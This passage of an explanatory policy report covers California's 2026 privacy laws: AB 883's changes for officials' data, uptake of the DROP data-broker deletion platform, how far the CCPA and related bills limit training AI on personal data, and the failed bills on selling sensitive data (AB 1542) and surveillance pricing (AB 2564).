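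ACLU California Action, a civil liberties group, opposed the faster process as unfair, seeing "no principled basis for elevating the concerns of a privileged few" over everyone else's protection. Oakland Privacy similarly noted that attackers also target election workers, journalists, teachers and reproductive health care staff, many of whom have less security than politicians. It also asked why officials could not fill in the DROP form themselves. Advertising groups argued that brokers had built their systems around 45 days, and that a separate ten-day process would lead to mistakes and might conflict with other laws that require companies to keep data. They asked for 45 days for everyone.

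Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, then agreed to drop the lists and the faster process and instead set a 30-day deadline for requests from all Californians. Senator Cabaldon, who chaired the committee that considered these changes, had proposed the same deadline in SB 1106. The compromise met the ACLU's main objection, though the group had not formally withdrawn its opposition by the end of June. The advertisers got a single deadline for all requests, but it was 15 days shorter than they wanted.

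CalPrivacy moved to support the bill. Its second request was met, since officials now enter their own details in DROP like anyone else. Its third no longer mattered because nobody has to compile a list. The agency got only part of the delay it had asked for. The provisions on officials start six months later than the April version proposed, rather than the year it wanted, and the 30-day deadline starts in January. But DROP no longer needs a special process for officials, which had been the main reason for requesting a delay.

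The law now requires public bodies to tell officials and judges that they can use DROP:

| Who must send the notice | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Secretary of State | State elected officials |
| Local filing officers | Local elected officials |
| Judicial Council | Judges, other than those of the State Bar Court |
| State Bar of California | State Bar Court judges, who hear cases of misconduct by lawyers |

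They must repeat this for newly elected officials and new judges. CalPrivacy will write the information that they send.

Officials and judges do get one advantage over other residents. The Attorney General, a county counsel or a city attorney can sue on their behalf if a broker fails to delete their data. The court can award compensation for actual losses, and punitive damages if the broker broke the law wilfully. The June version also let officials and judges sue brokers themselves. The Consumer Data Industry Association objected that this would duplicate CalPrivacy's enforcement, and the final text allows only the government lawyers to sue. The rules on notices and lawsuits start on July 1, 2027.

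AB 883 may protect officials' home addresses less than its history suggests. A broker can keep an address it lawfully obtained from public property records, because publicly available information is exempt. The Senate privacy committee's analysis suggested that even hacked or maliciously published details could count as publicly available "in theory". That seems unlikely for hacked data, which would normally meet none of the CCPA's three tests for publicly available information. It is more plausible for an address that the official shared freely and an acquaintance then posted.

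### How many people use DROP

More than 600,000 Californians now use DROP, Smalley reported on November 24 (*California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, 2026). That is about 1.5% of the state's population. The figures below come from CalPrivacy's announcements and its *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), the Senate privacy committee's analysis, and PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks*.

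| Date | People signed up | Registered brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | DROP not yet open | 459 |
| December 2025 | DROP not yet open | More than 540 |
| January 20, 2026 | More than 150,000 | No figure |
| February 2026 | 242,000 | More than 575 |
| June 2026 | More than 300,000 | 581 |
| Early October 2026 | More than 550,000 | More than 650 |
| November 24, 2026 | More than 600,000 | No figure |

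Sign-ups nearly doubled between June and October, when brokers started deleting data. CalPrivacy reported in its October 6 post that 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100. It said these results covered the first three months of processing, although only a little over two months had passed since August 1. By late November, the average had risen to more than 200 deletions per user.

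If each deletion represents a different broker, a little under a third of registered brokers have deleted data about the average user. The others may have had no matching record, claimed an exemption, opted the person out or not yet finished. Tobin (2026) pointed out in *The Fine Print*, on the blog of the privacy app Sirveil, that the November figure is hard to interpret because CalPrivacy did not explain how it counts a deletion. The numbers also depend on brokers' own reports. In October the agency said nearly 100 million consumer profiles had been "reported deleted", which is roughly consistent with the later average.

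Starting January 1, 2028, brokers must undergo an independent audit every three years. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* describes an industry letter that asked CalPrivacy to limit enforcement during the first year of DROP compliance.

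## Do the new laws limit training AI on personal data?

None of the ten privacy bills that Newsom signed in 2026 sets general rules for training AI. SB 354 comes closest, but it covers only insurers, and it mostly confirms that they may use customers' data to develop pricing models. For other companies, the limits are indirect. The main one is SB 923's wider right to delete, which also covers data that a business keeps for training. Some older laws and CalPrivacy's regulations add other duties.

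Legislators have tried and failed to regulate training directly. AB 2877, a 2024 bill, would have barred AI developers covered by the CCPA from training on the personal information of children under 16 without permission. Even with permission, developers would have had to de-identify and aggregate the data first, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an analysis of a related bill. The legal blog Byte Back reported that AB 2877 died in the Senate. AB 2027, a 2026 bill on training AI with workers' data, also failed.

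### Earlier laws on AI and personal data

AB 1008, which Newsom signed on September 28, 2024, amended the CCPA to mention AI systems that can output personal information. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, was concerned that chatbots could repeat Californians' personal details from their training data.

An earlier draft instead named "the model weights of artificial neural networks", the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Industry groups told the Senate Judiciary Committee that weights contain no personal data that anyone could extract and link to an individual, so a company could not carry out a deletion request on them. Bauer-Kahan argued that language models work like compressed files, citing a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. She suggested that without the bill, a company could avoid the rules on selling a spreadsheet of personal data by putting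 the data into a model and selling the model. But she agreed to replace the reference to weights with the present wording.

A group of trade associations then asked Newsom to veto the bill. Their request, *CA AB 1008 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that the paper showed only that language models are good at compressing other files, not that every AI system is a compressed copy of its training data. The criticism is fair, but the bill's final wording does not rely on comparing AI systems to compressed files. The test under AB 1008 is whether a system can output personal information, and some systems can. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, noted that Indiana University researchers had got ChatGPT's model to output names and email addresses of *New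 York Times* reporters.

AB 2013, also from 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including what the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* calls "high-level summaries of the datasets". Developers must disclose whether the data include personal information and whether they bought or licensed any of the data. The summaries describe whole datasets, so Californians cannot use them to find out whether a developer has their data.

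SB 361, a 2025 law, expanded the information that data brokers must disclose when they register with the state (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025, *California Tech Legislation Roundup*). Among other things, a broker must now disclose whether it has sold consumers' data to a generative AI developer, or shared it with one, in the past year. It does not have to name the developer or the people whose data it sold. The CCPA's right to know has a similar gap, because it gives people the categories of companies that received their data but not the companies' names.

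### Which developers the CCPA covers

These rights are useful only against a company that the CCPA covers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 923 (Becker)* (2026) gives OpenAI as an example of a non-profit outside the law, but a for-profit public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, has run the business since a restructuring in October 2025. A public benefit corporation has to consider a public mission as well as profit, but its shareholders can gain financially, so the CCPA can cover it. OpenAI's revenue is far above the law's revenue threshold.

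The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the corporation's board. That power counts as control under the CCPA, so the law would also cover the foundation if it received consumers' data from the corporation.

Common Crawl is a better example of the gap the committee's staff had in mind. It is a non-profit that copies large parts of the web and publishes the results, which many AI developers use for training. Anyone with a complaint about that data would have to complain to the developers.

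### Three routes into a training set

Suppose Maria, who lives in Fresno, wants a chatbot developer covered by the CCPA to remove her data from its training files. Her rights depend on how the developer got the data.

| Route | Example | Can she have it deleted? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought from a broker | An estimate of her income | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | She may not know who bought it |
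| Given by her as a customer | Her conversations with the chatbot | Yes, already | The developer may claim an exception |
| Scraped from the web | Her public blog | Usually not | Publicly available information is exempt |

### Data bought from a broker

From January, SB 923 will make the developer delete the income estimate if Maria asks.

She can also send a request to the broker. A request through DROP does not reach companies that have already bought a copy of her data, but an ordinary CCPA request can, because the business that receives it must also notify those buyers, according to the final text of SB 923 on CalMatters.

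This duty had little effect on brokers until SB 923 extended the deletion right to the data they actually hold. Someone worried about AI training therefore has a reason to send a broker a CCPA request as well as a DROP request. Sending the CCPA request first makes sense because the broker may be unable to trace its buyers once it has deleted the file. A broker that has sold the same data hundreds of times may still argue that notifying every buyer would take disproportionate effort, which the law accepts as an excuse.

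### Data that a customer provides

Even before SB 923, Maria could ask the developer to delete her chatbot conversations, because the developer had collected them from her. But she has no general right to stop the developer from training on them. CalPrivacy considered a limited version of this right in its March 2024 draft regulations, which, as Mahoney described, would have let people opt out of the use of their data to train ADMT. The final regulations do not include this opt-out.

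The developer does need her consent if training goes beyond the purposes the CCPA allows. She can also limit the use of sensitive information, such as what she tells the chatbot about her health. That right is a weak protection against training, because the company may still use the information to improve its own service.

If Maria asks for deletion, the developer may try to rely on the exception for internal uses. It would have to meet every part of the test:

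- **It needs to keep her information.** The exception applies only if keeping the data is reasonably necessary for the use. A model trained on millions of conversations will rarely depend on hers.
- **The use is solely internal.** A model that helps the company's own staff sort support requests might qualify. A chatbot that the company offers to the public is much harder to describe as internal, especially if it could repeat what she wrote.
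- **The use matches her expectations and the context in which she gave the information.** Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter might expect the company to check its answers for quality. She is less likely to expect it to build an unrelated product with the letter.

The exception may cover some small models that support the service a customer uses, but it is a poor fit for training a general-purpose chatbot.

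The CCPA lists the reasons a company may keep personal data after a consumer asks for its deletion. The research exception on that list covers only public or peer-reviewed research, and only with the consumer's informed consent. A company might also point to the CCPA's broader list of "business purposes", which the California Legislature reprinted in SB 435. That list includes "internal research for technological development and demonstration", which sounds like AI development, but it describes reasons for using data, not for keeping it after a deletion request.

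Companies have a stronger case for an exception for some kinds of training. For example, a bank may keep data that it reasonably needs for security, so it could argue that it may keep the records of a fraudulent payment to train a fraud detector. Even then, its use of the records must be necessary and proportionate.

### Data scraped from the web

If the developer copied Maria's public blog, she usually has no CCPA rights over the copy. She made the posts public, so the law does not treat them as personal information. SB 923 leaves this exclusion in place. AB 1008 has the same limit, so a model that reproduces one of her public posts is not outputting personal information as the law defines it.

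The exclusion also affects the other two routes, since a broker's file may include property records. But it matters most for scraping, because scrapers mainly collect pages that anyone can open. *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* (Francis, Do and Gray) notes that training datasets often come from publicly available information that US privacy laws exempt.

Some scraped data is still personal information, such as faceprints that a developer extracts from public photos without people's knowledge, or a post that someone shared only with friends.

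The exclusion is harder to apply to stolen data. Bauer-Kahan pointed to a 2024 leak of more than 26 billion records, including data from LinkedIn and Twitter users, and to earlier breaches whose contents later appeared online. Nobody made those records public lawfully, but the exclusion also applies when a business has "a reasonable basis to believe" that the consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made the information public. If stolen addresses reappear on a page that looks like an ordinary directory, a developer could argue that it had such a basis. Maria would also have to learn that the developer had scraped the page.

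An early version of AB 1008 would have changed this. Its definition of "publicly available" excluded anything a company gathered from websites by "automated mass data extraction techniques". Industry groups objected that the method someone uses to read public information does not make it private, and that the clause would violate the First Amendment and disrupt research and public safety work. As written, the clause would also have applied to search engines. Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove it, and the digest on CalMatters' *AB 1008* (2024) shows that the final version only specifies the formats in which personal information can exist.

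### SB 435, the failed attempt to narrow the exclusion

Senator Aisha Wahab took a different approach in SB 435. Her bill did not mention scraping. It would have changed two of the three tests for publicly available information:

| Information | Current law | Under SB 435 |
|---|---|---|
| From government records | Exempt | Exempt |
| Made public by the consumer or widely distributed media | Exempt if the business reasonably believes this | Exempt only if this is true |
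| Made available by someone the consumer told | Exempt unless the consumer restricted the audience | No longer exempt on this ground |

SB 435 began as a proposal on backup power in care homes for the elderly. A later version would have protected sensitive information even when it was publicly available, but the Assembly privacy committee rejected it in 2025 on a 7–5 vote. Wahab replaced the text again on June 9, 2026. The 39–0 Senate vote for the bill shown at the top of the committee's analysis took place in June 2025, so it was not a vote on the 2026 wording.

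Supporters included Consumer Reports, Oakland Privacy, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, the California Teachers Association and the union SEIU California. Consumer Reports called the exclusion ambiguous in *SB 435 (Wahab) Defending Californians’ Privacy Act* (2026). Its main concern was that, under the current wording, anything a person tells a single company is arguably public unless they instruct the company not to pass it on. It said this reading could "swallow the whole of CCPA", since people deal with dozens of companies a day and have no standard way to give such instructions.

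A court would probably resist such an extreme reading, because it would make the rights to delete data and stop its sale almost meaningless. But the wording could support it, and data brokers have a financial reason to argue for it. Mahoney recommended in July 2026 that CalPrivacy's board support the bill, partly because it would help address "the mass scraping of online data".

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026) sets out the arguments of the bill's opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Data Industry Association, TechNet and the Association of National Advertisers. They argued that if a speaker let an event organiser put her name on a public list, that information could lose its public status under SB 435 even though she never asked anyone to restrict it. This example is weaker than it looks, because a business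 could often still show that the speaker had made the information public herself through the organiser.

The two sides also disagreed about the words "reasonable basis to believe". Consumer Reports called this a subjective test that depends on a company's opinion, and Mahoney argued that a business could escape the law "simply by asserting a belief". Both overstated the problem. The belief must have a reasonable basis, so the opponents were right that the existing test is largely objective. They were also right that the change would expose companies to liability for facts they could not have known, such as a government office's failure to redact a record. An AI developer that scrapes billions of pages would find it close to impossible to check how each item became public.

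On the constitutional question, the opponents cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court case that treated creating and disseminating information as speech. Committee staff replied that the law in *Sorrell* restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing data for marketing but allowed it for other purposes. SB 435 did not single out a message or viewpoint in this way. The opponents also noted that voters had widened the exclusion in 2020. The staff suggested that voters probably did not foresee how quickly companies would pass sensitive data around.

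The Assembly Appropriations Committee held SB 435 on August 13, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB435* (2026), and the bill lapsed at the end of the session.

Even if SB 435 had passed, developers could have scraped Maria's blog, because she published it herself. The bill would have helped her more with what other people posted about her. If she told a friend about an illness and the friend mentioned it on a public forum, she could have asked the developer to delete the scraped copy. The abandoned clause in AB 1008 would have restricted AI training far more.

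### Deleting a record from a trained model

Deleting Maria's conversations from the training files does not remove their effect on a model already trained on them. During training, a model makes predictions about examples, and software adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. The finished model has no separate entry for Maria that an engineer could erase. Her conversations may have changed many weights very slightly, or the model may have memorised a passage and be able to repeat it.

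The surest solution is to retrain the model without Maria's data, but this is too expensive to do for each request. Researchers are therefore developing "machine unlearning", which changes an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Francis and colleagues, writing after AB 1008 became law in 2024, described this work as being at an early stage. It is also hard to confirm that unlearning has worked, because a model that no longer gives Maria's address when asked directly may still reveal it when the question is worded differently.

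California's deletion rules do not deal with this difference clearly. AB 1008 recognises that an AI system can contain personal information, but the CCPA tells a business to delete information "from its records", and it does not explain whether a model is a record. An Assembly analysis from August 2024, which Francis and colleagues describe, listed four ways for a company to comply:

1. filter what goes into the system and what comes out;
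2. leave the person's information out of the training data;
3. train the model further so that it stops producing the information;
4. change the model's parameters directly for the same purpose.

The analysis suggests that a company can comply by stopping the system from outputting the information, even if some trace remains in the model. AB 1008's wording fits this view because it refers to systems "capable of outputting" personal information, and a "system" can include the filters around a model. If a filter reliably blocks Maria's address, the developer can argue that the system as a whole is no longer capable of outputting it.

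The opposing argument is that a filter hides information without deleting it. Anyone with direct access to the model could bypass the filter, which is a serious weakness if the developer releases the weights. Francis and colleagues add that a company has to keep personal information to recognise and block it. California law makes this less of a problem than it may seem, because SB 923 allows suppression lists for purchased data and the CCPA already allowed companies to keep a confidential record of deletion requests.

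Output filtering therefore seems defensible, if it works, for a model whose weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer would have a much weaker case for relying on it if others can download the model. Francis and colleagues note that if a downloadable model contains personal information, selling or licensing it could carry the same duties as selling a database.

CalPrivacy interprets the CCPA's rights as applying to personal information in AI systems. Mahoney wrote in the 2024 memo that companies must respond to requests to access, correct, delete or stop the sale of that information. But the memo did not cover how to delete information from a model, or whether a filter would satisfy a deletion request.

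European regulators have disagreed about whether models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. Denmark's authority made a similar assumption in 2023. But in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must assess each case. The board's ChatGPT task force had warned in an earlier report that companies cannot excuse breaking the law by saying that compliance is technically impossible.

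These views interpret European law. Hamburg's argument would be harder to make in California, where the statute expressly mentions AI systems.

The same question is simpler for models that score people. A retailer's model that predicts how much Maria will spend needs her data as an input. If the retailer deletes that data and the score, it can no longer run the prediction. Her old purchases may still slightly affect the model's weights, but unless the model has memorised something about her, there is little left to delete.

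### When training requires a risk assessment

CalPrivacy's regulations make some companies assess the risks before they train a model. This duty applies whether or not anyone has made a request. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, it covers personal information that a business intends to use to train:

- ADMT for a significant decision, such as whether someone gets a loan or a job;
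- facial recognition, emotion recognition, or other technology that verifies identity or identifies or profiles people from physical or biological characteristics.

A business that leaves the training to others must still do the assessment if it intends to let them use the data for these purposes, as Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* explains.

The assessment must identify the specific purpose, the categories of information, how the business will collect and disclose it, the benefits, and the possible harm to consumers and its causes. The business must complete it before starting the activity. If the activity began before 2026 and continues, the deadline is December 31, 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025), businesses must regularly send CalPrivacy information about their assessments and provide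 the full reports if the agency or the Attorney General asks for them.

The 2024 draft would have required assessments for large language models trained on personal information. In the final version, the California Privacy Protection Agency removed the definition of "artificial intelligence" as no longer necessary and changed the definition of "train". Under that version, training a general-purpose chatbot does not by itself require an assessment. A developer may still need one for another reason, such as processing sensitive personal information or intending the model to make decisions about loans.

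The duty also depends on the definition of personal information. A company that trains a hiring tool entirely on public web pages could argue that it is not processing personal information and needs no assessment for the training. It would still need one before using the tool to make significant decisions about applicants, because that use separately requires an assessment.

### AB 2027 and training on workers' data

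AB 2027, by Assemblymember Ward, would have been the most direct limit on AI training in the 2026 session. It would have banned employers from using a worker's personal information to train AI to "replicate, automate, or replace" the worker's job, or from giving the information to others for that purpose. A software vendor could not have used data about its clients' workers to build such a system for sale to other customers. The ban would have applied to public and private employers and protected independent contractors as well as employees.

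The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that monitoring software can record every part of how people do their jobs, so workers "may be unknowingly training their robot replacements". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2027 (Ward)* (2026) cites a count of 54,836 announced US layoffs in 2025 that employers attributed to AI. It also cites a reason to be careful with such figures, a survey of 1,000 hiring managers in which 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better to stakeholders.

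The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill would discourage tools that help workers, and groups representing cities and counties feared that agencies would not know which AI systems they could still train. The committee's staff partly agreed with the Chamber, pointing out that automating a repetitive task can leave a worker with more interesting work. They suggested that Ward reconsider the ban on "automation" and "replication", but defended including contractors, citing the AI cameras that Amazon uses to monitor delivery drivers who work for other companies.

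An amendment in April narrowed the bill from "worker data" to "personal information" as the CCPA defines it. This addressed some of the Chamber's concerns about routine disclosures, but it also created a large gap because the CCPA's definition excludes de-identified data. An AI system can learn how to handle a customer complaint without knowing which employee handled it. An employer that properly removed the identifying details from its call recordings could probably have used them to train an AI system to replace the employees who took the calls.

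The penalty would have been up to $500 per violation. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors could have enforced the ban, and workers or their unions could have sued. The privacy committee approved the bill 10 to 3 on April 21, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on May 14, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2027* (2026). The full Assembly never voted on it.

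## Why did the bans on selling sensitive data and on surveillance pricing fail?

Assemblymember Chris Ward wrote both bills, which failed at different stages. AB 1542 would have banned businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information. The Legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 27, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1542* (2026). AB 2564 would have stopped retailers from using shoppers' personal information to set customised prices. Each house passed a version of it, but the Assembly never voted on the Senate's changes, so it did not reach the governor.

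The votes below come from LegiScan's *CA AB1542* (2026) and LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026).

| Stage | AB 1542 (sensitive data) | AB 2564 (surveillance pricing) |
|---|---|---|
| First Assembly vote | 42–19 on May 27 | 42–21 on May 27 |
| Senate vote | 31–4 on August 28 | 22–14 on August 31 |
| Assembly vote on the Senate's changes | Approved August 30 | None |
| Governor | Vetoed September 27 | Never received the bill |

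A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 21 in the 40-member Senate, so AB 2564 passed each house with one vote to spare.

### What AB 1542 would have banned

The CCPA lets a business sell or share an adult's sensitive information, such as a diagnosis or an exact location, until that person objects. With some exceptions, the final version of AB 1542 would have banned businesses, service providers and contractors from selling sensitive personal information to third parties or sharing it with them, even if the consumer had not objected.

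One exception covered disclosures that the consumer directs, which the CCPA already does not count as selling or sharing. Ward agreed to refer to this rule in the bill, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1542 (Ward)* (2026). For example, a patient could still have told a health app to send her readings to a new doctor.

The ban also would not have applied to a clinic sending data to a billing company under a service-provider contract, or to a fitness app using its own customers' heart-rate data.

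### The case for the ban

Ward's main concern was location data. He told the Senate committee that companies were collecting and selling records of people's visits to protests, places of worship, shelters and reproductive health clinics. He cited reports that federal agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), had bought this data to watch and detain people, and argued that buying it let the agencies avoid legal safeguards.

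AB 1542 would probably have covered a broker's sale to ICE. The CCPA does not stop businesses from cooperating with law enforcement, so a broker might have claimed that the ban did not apply. But a commercial sale of records of thousands of people's movements is hard to describe as cooperation.

Selling data also creates more copies for criminals to steal. In January 2025, hackers claimed to have taken a large amount of phone location data from Gravy Analytics, whose subsidiary Venntel had sold such data to the US government. A ban on sales would have left firms like Gravy with less data, though hackers could still have attacked the apps that collected it.

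The committee's staff also gave examples of companies that few people think of as data sellers. Consumer Reports found that Tonal, which makes home gym equipment, says it may collect data about a user's pregnancy. A Mozilla Foundation review of 25 car brands found that Nissan said it could sell information about drivers' sexual activity and health diagnoses. These findings are based largely on what the companies say they may do, so they do not prove that any company sold such data.

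Supporters had a separate argument for a ban instead of a consent rule. A coalition that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Equal Rights Advocates and SEIU California told the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee that people face "so many consent requests that they have lost their meaning". The requests rarely explain who will receive the data, and people often can't use the product without agreeing. The coalition also pointed out that nobody can take data back after a company has sold it.

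In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule to limit data brokers' sales of financial data, credit histories and Social Security numbers, but it withdrew the proposal under President Trump. The committee's staff noted that concern about data sales was bipartisan, since Texas's Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton, had acted against car manufacturers for selling driving data.

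Maryland had already passed a stricter law than AB 1542. The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act bans companies from selling sensitive data. It also bans them from collecting, processing or sharing it unless this is strictly necessary to provide or maintain a product or service that the person requested. AB 1542 would have added no limits on collection. Maryland's law makes it harder to call a ban on sales extreme, but the committee's staff cited no evidence of how the law had affected businesses or residents there.

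### The case against the ban

Opponents included advertising groups, retailers, credit unions, property insurers and the California Chamber of Commerce. The advertising groups argued that the CCPA already gives people notice and a right to limit the use of their sensitive data. They said AB 1542 would have replaced this with a "one-size-fits-all prohibition" that blocked useful practices even when people understood and accepted them.

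The Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups asked instead for an opt-in rule, which would have required companies to get express consent before selling or sharing sensitive data. The groups compared this to phone location settings, where a user can refuse an app access and later allow it if a feature does not work without it.

This proposal was stricter than current law, which does not require an adult's permission. The veto left current law in place, so companies can sell sensitive data more freely than they could have under the rule their own trade groups proposed.

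The ban on selling sensitive data would have hurt advertising. Apps that let advertising networks target people by their exact location would have had to stop or find another method. But advertisers could still have targeted people by town or district, because only precise location counts as sensitive. Free apps that depend on income from selling precise location data had the most to lose, and some might have started charging or closed.

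Fraud prevention is a harder case. When a bank hires a company as its service provider to check payments, sending it data is not a sale. But if several banks put customers' identity numbers into a shared database, and each gets access in return for contributing, that exchange could count as "valuable consideration" and therefore be a sale. Banks already have a reason to avoid such arrangements, because current law would let a fraudster opt out of the sale.

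### Would the ban have taken away consumers' choice?

The Network Advertising Initiative's *AB 1542* (2026), a letter asking Newsom for a veto, objected that the ban would apply even when consumers had consented to a sale. The exception for directed disclosures answers part of this objection. Consider three things that the user of a fitness app might do:

- **She asks the app to send her heart-rate records to her doctor.** She has directed the disclosure, so AB 1542 would have allowed it.
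- **She presses a button to send her exercise data to a named insurer in return for a discount.** This would probably also have been allowed, since she chose both the data and the recipient.
- **She ticks a box at sign-up that lets the app sell her health data to its "partners".** She has consented to a sale, but it is hard to argue that she has directed one. The ban would probably have applied.

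The CCPA's wording supports this distinction. This exception uses "directs," but the law uses "consent" elsewhere, such as in the rule on when a business may resume using data after someone has limited its use. A court would probably give the two words different meanings.

The opponents were therefore right that people would have lost the choice to give a company general permission to sell their sensitive data, though they could still have sent it to someone themselves. Whether that loss matters depends on whether people understand what they agree to when they tick a consent box, and the supporters had good reasons to doubt that they do.

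The line between consent and an instruction would still have caused disputes. A company could have rewritten its consent request as an instruction, with a button such as "Send my location to these 40 companies". If regulators had accepted that, AB 1542 would have worked much like the opt-in rule the Chamber of Commerce wanted.

### Newsom's veto

By September 2, advertising groups were asking for a veto of the bill banning sales of sensitive data, according to MediaPost's *Ad Groups Seek Veto Of California Bill Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). Newsom vetoed it on the same day he signed SB 923, AB 883 and SB 354. According to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*, he objected that a "categorical ban" was "a step too far".

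That wording is close to the advertisers' main complaint, and it suggests that he objected more to the breadth of the ban than to restricting sales. SB 354 also supports this reading, because it bans insurers from selling personal information but has more exceptions and covers only one industry.

An opt-in version might not have satisfied Newsom either. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required consent before a business sold, shared, disclosed or used the personal information of anyone under 18 (Office of the Governor, *AB 1949 Veto Message*, 2024). But that bill was much broader in other ways, covering every kind of personal information and requiring consent even for a company's own use of the data. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any new version of AB 1542 will go to a different governor.

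Consumer Reports, which sponsored AB 1542 with the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, responded to the veto the next day in *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*. Matt Schwartz, a policy analyst there, called it "a gift to data brokers, scammers, and spammy marketers". He said selling sensitive data leads to stalking, identity theft and predatory targeting, and that Consumer Reports would work with California's policymakers in the next session.

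According to Consumer Reports, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia passed laws in 2026 that ban or heavily restrict the sale of certain sensitive information, and Maryland and Oregon did so earlier. A company that sells location data nationwide may therefore need to treat Californians differently from residents of these states, or apply the strictest rule to everyone.

### What protects sensitive data now

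Sensitive information keeps the protections it had before AB 1542. People can limit how a business uses it but still have to opt out to stop its sale, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill.

An adult who wants something close to AB 1542's protection has to combine several existing rights:

1. Turn on an opt-out signal in the browser.
2. Ask the businesses that hold sensitive information to limit their use of it.
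3. Use DROP to have registered data brokers delete their copies.
4. From January 1, 2027, use SB 923 to make other companies delete data that they bought.

These steps take time and leave gaps. A browser signal may not reach a phone app or a car, and a person can send requests only to companies they know about.

### What the ban would have meant for profiling and AI

AB 1542 targeted sellers of sensitive data, but it would also have affected buyers. It would have stopped a marketing firm from buying a list of people with diabetes from a broker covered by the CCPA, and an AI developer from buying identifiable health records from a fitness app to train a diagnostic tool.

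Buyers would still have had other sources:

- **Their own customers.** A company could have trained a model on sensitive data that it collected itself, which would have favoured large companies with many users.
- **De-identified data.** The ban would not have covered it, and it is enough for many kinds of training.
- **Publicly available information.** A company could still have bought or scraped public posts that reveal someone's religion or health.
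- **A merger.** A company could have bought a whole business together with its customer data.

Profiling firms could also have inferred sensitive facts from ordinary data, so the ban would have made sensitive profiles harder to buy without preventing companies from creating them. A record that describes a woman as pregnant would probably count as health information, which a broker could not have sold. But the broker could still have sold her shopping history, and the buyer could have used software to predict from it that she was pregnant.

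AB 1542's ban on selling sensitive data could also have affected sales of AI models, because under AB 1008 AI systems can contain personal information. The ban might have made it unlawful to sell a model that could output identifiable patients' diagnoses, which would have given developers a stronger reason to remove sensitive data before training.

### AB 446 and AB 2564

Ward had first tried to ban surveillance pricing in 2025 with AB 446. Its sponsors were Consumer Reports, Consumer Watchdog and the United Food and Commercial Workers Western States Council, according to Consumer Reports' *California’s Surveillance Pricing Protection Act (AB 446) fails to advance California legislature*. The Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed the bill to grocery stores, and Ward decided not to continue with what he called "watered-down half measures".

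He introduced AB 2564 in February 2026 to cover retailers more generally. The final text, which CalMatters' *AB 2564* (2026) publishes with the committees' analyses, gives surveillance pricing two meanings:

1. offering or setting a customised price for a particular consumer or group, based at least partly on personal information and determined at least partly by software that uses statistical modelling, AI or other data processing;
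2. random variations in the prices that different consumers see on a website, app or similar technology.

Surveillance pricing differs from dynamic pricing, in which a price rises and falls with demand for everyone, as when a restaurant charges all its customers more at lunchtime. It also differs from price-fixing through shared software, which is the subject of AB 325, an antitrust law in force since January 2026 (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji).

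Earlier versions of AB 2564 covered only personal information collected through "electronic surveillance technology", such as cameras and device tracking. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill gave examples of this technology without defining it, and compared this to defining pets as including dogs or cats, which leaves it unclear whether fish count. The Assembly privacy committee's staff thought the wording was clear enough.

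Amendments on August 21 removed the phrase. This ended the argument over its meaning but widened the ban to cover any personal information, including details a shopper had typed into a form. The bill also used only the first paragraph of the CCPA's definition of personal information and left out the later paragraph that excludes publicly available information, so the ban would probably have covered a price based on someone's public posts too.

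Unlike the CCPA, AB 2564 had no revenue or data threshold, so it would have applied to small shops too. But it covered only goods, not services, and it exempted car dealers that follow a separate law on showing the total price.

### Which prices and discounts the bill allowed

A retailer could still have held a sale open to everyone, with prices set without personal information. It could also have charged customers different prices if the difference came solely from the cost of supplying them, or from the costs of an auction or negotiation.

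Other discounts could have used personal information, as long as the final price was lower than a genuine, publicly disclosed market price. A retailer could have offered one to:

- someone who was cancelling a subscription or membership;
- a former member or subscriber it wanted to win back;
- a first-time visitor to its website or app;
- a customer who had bought a similar product, saved the item or left it in an online cart;
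- members of a loyalty programme, broad groups such as students or veterans, and people who met conditions that anyone could potentially meet, such as joining a mailing list.

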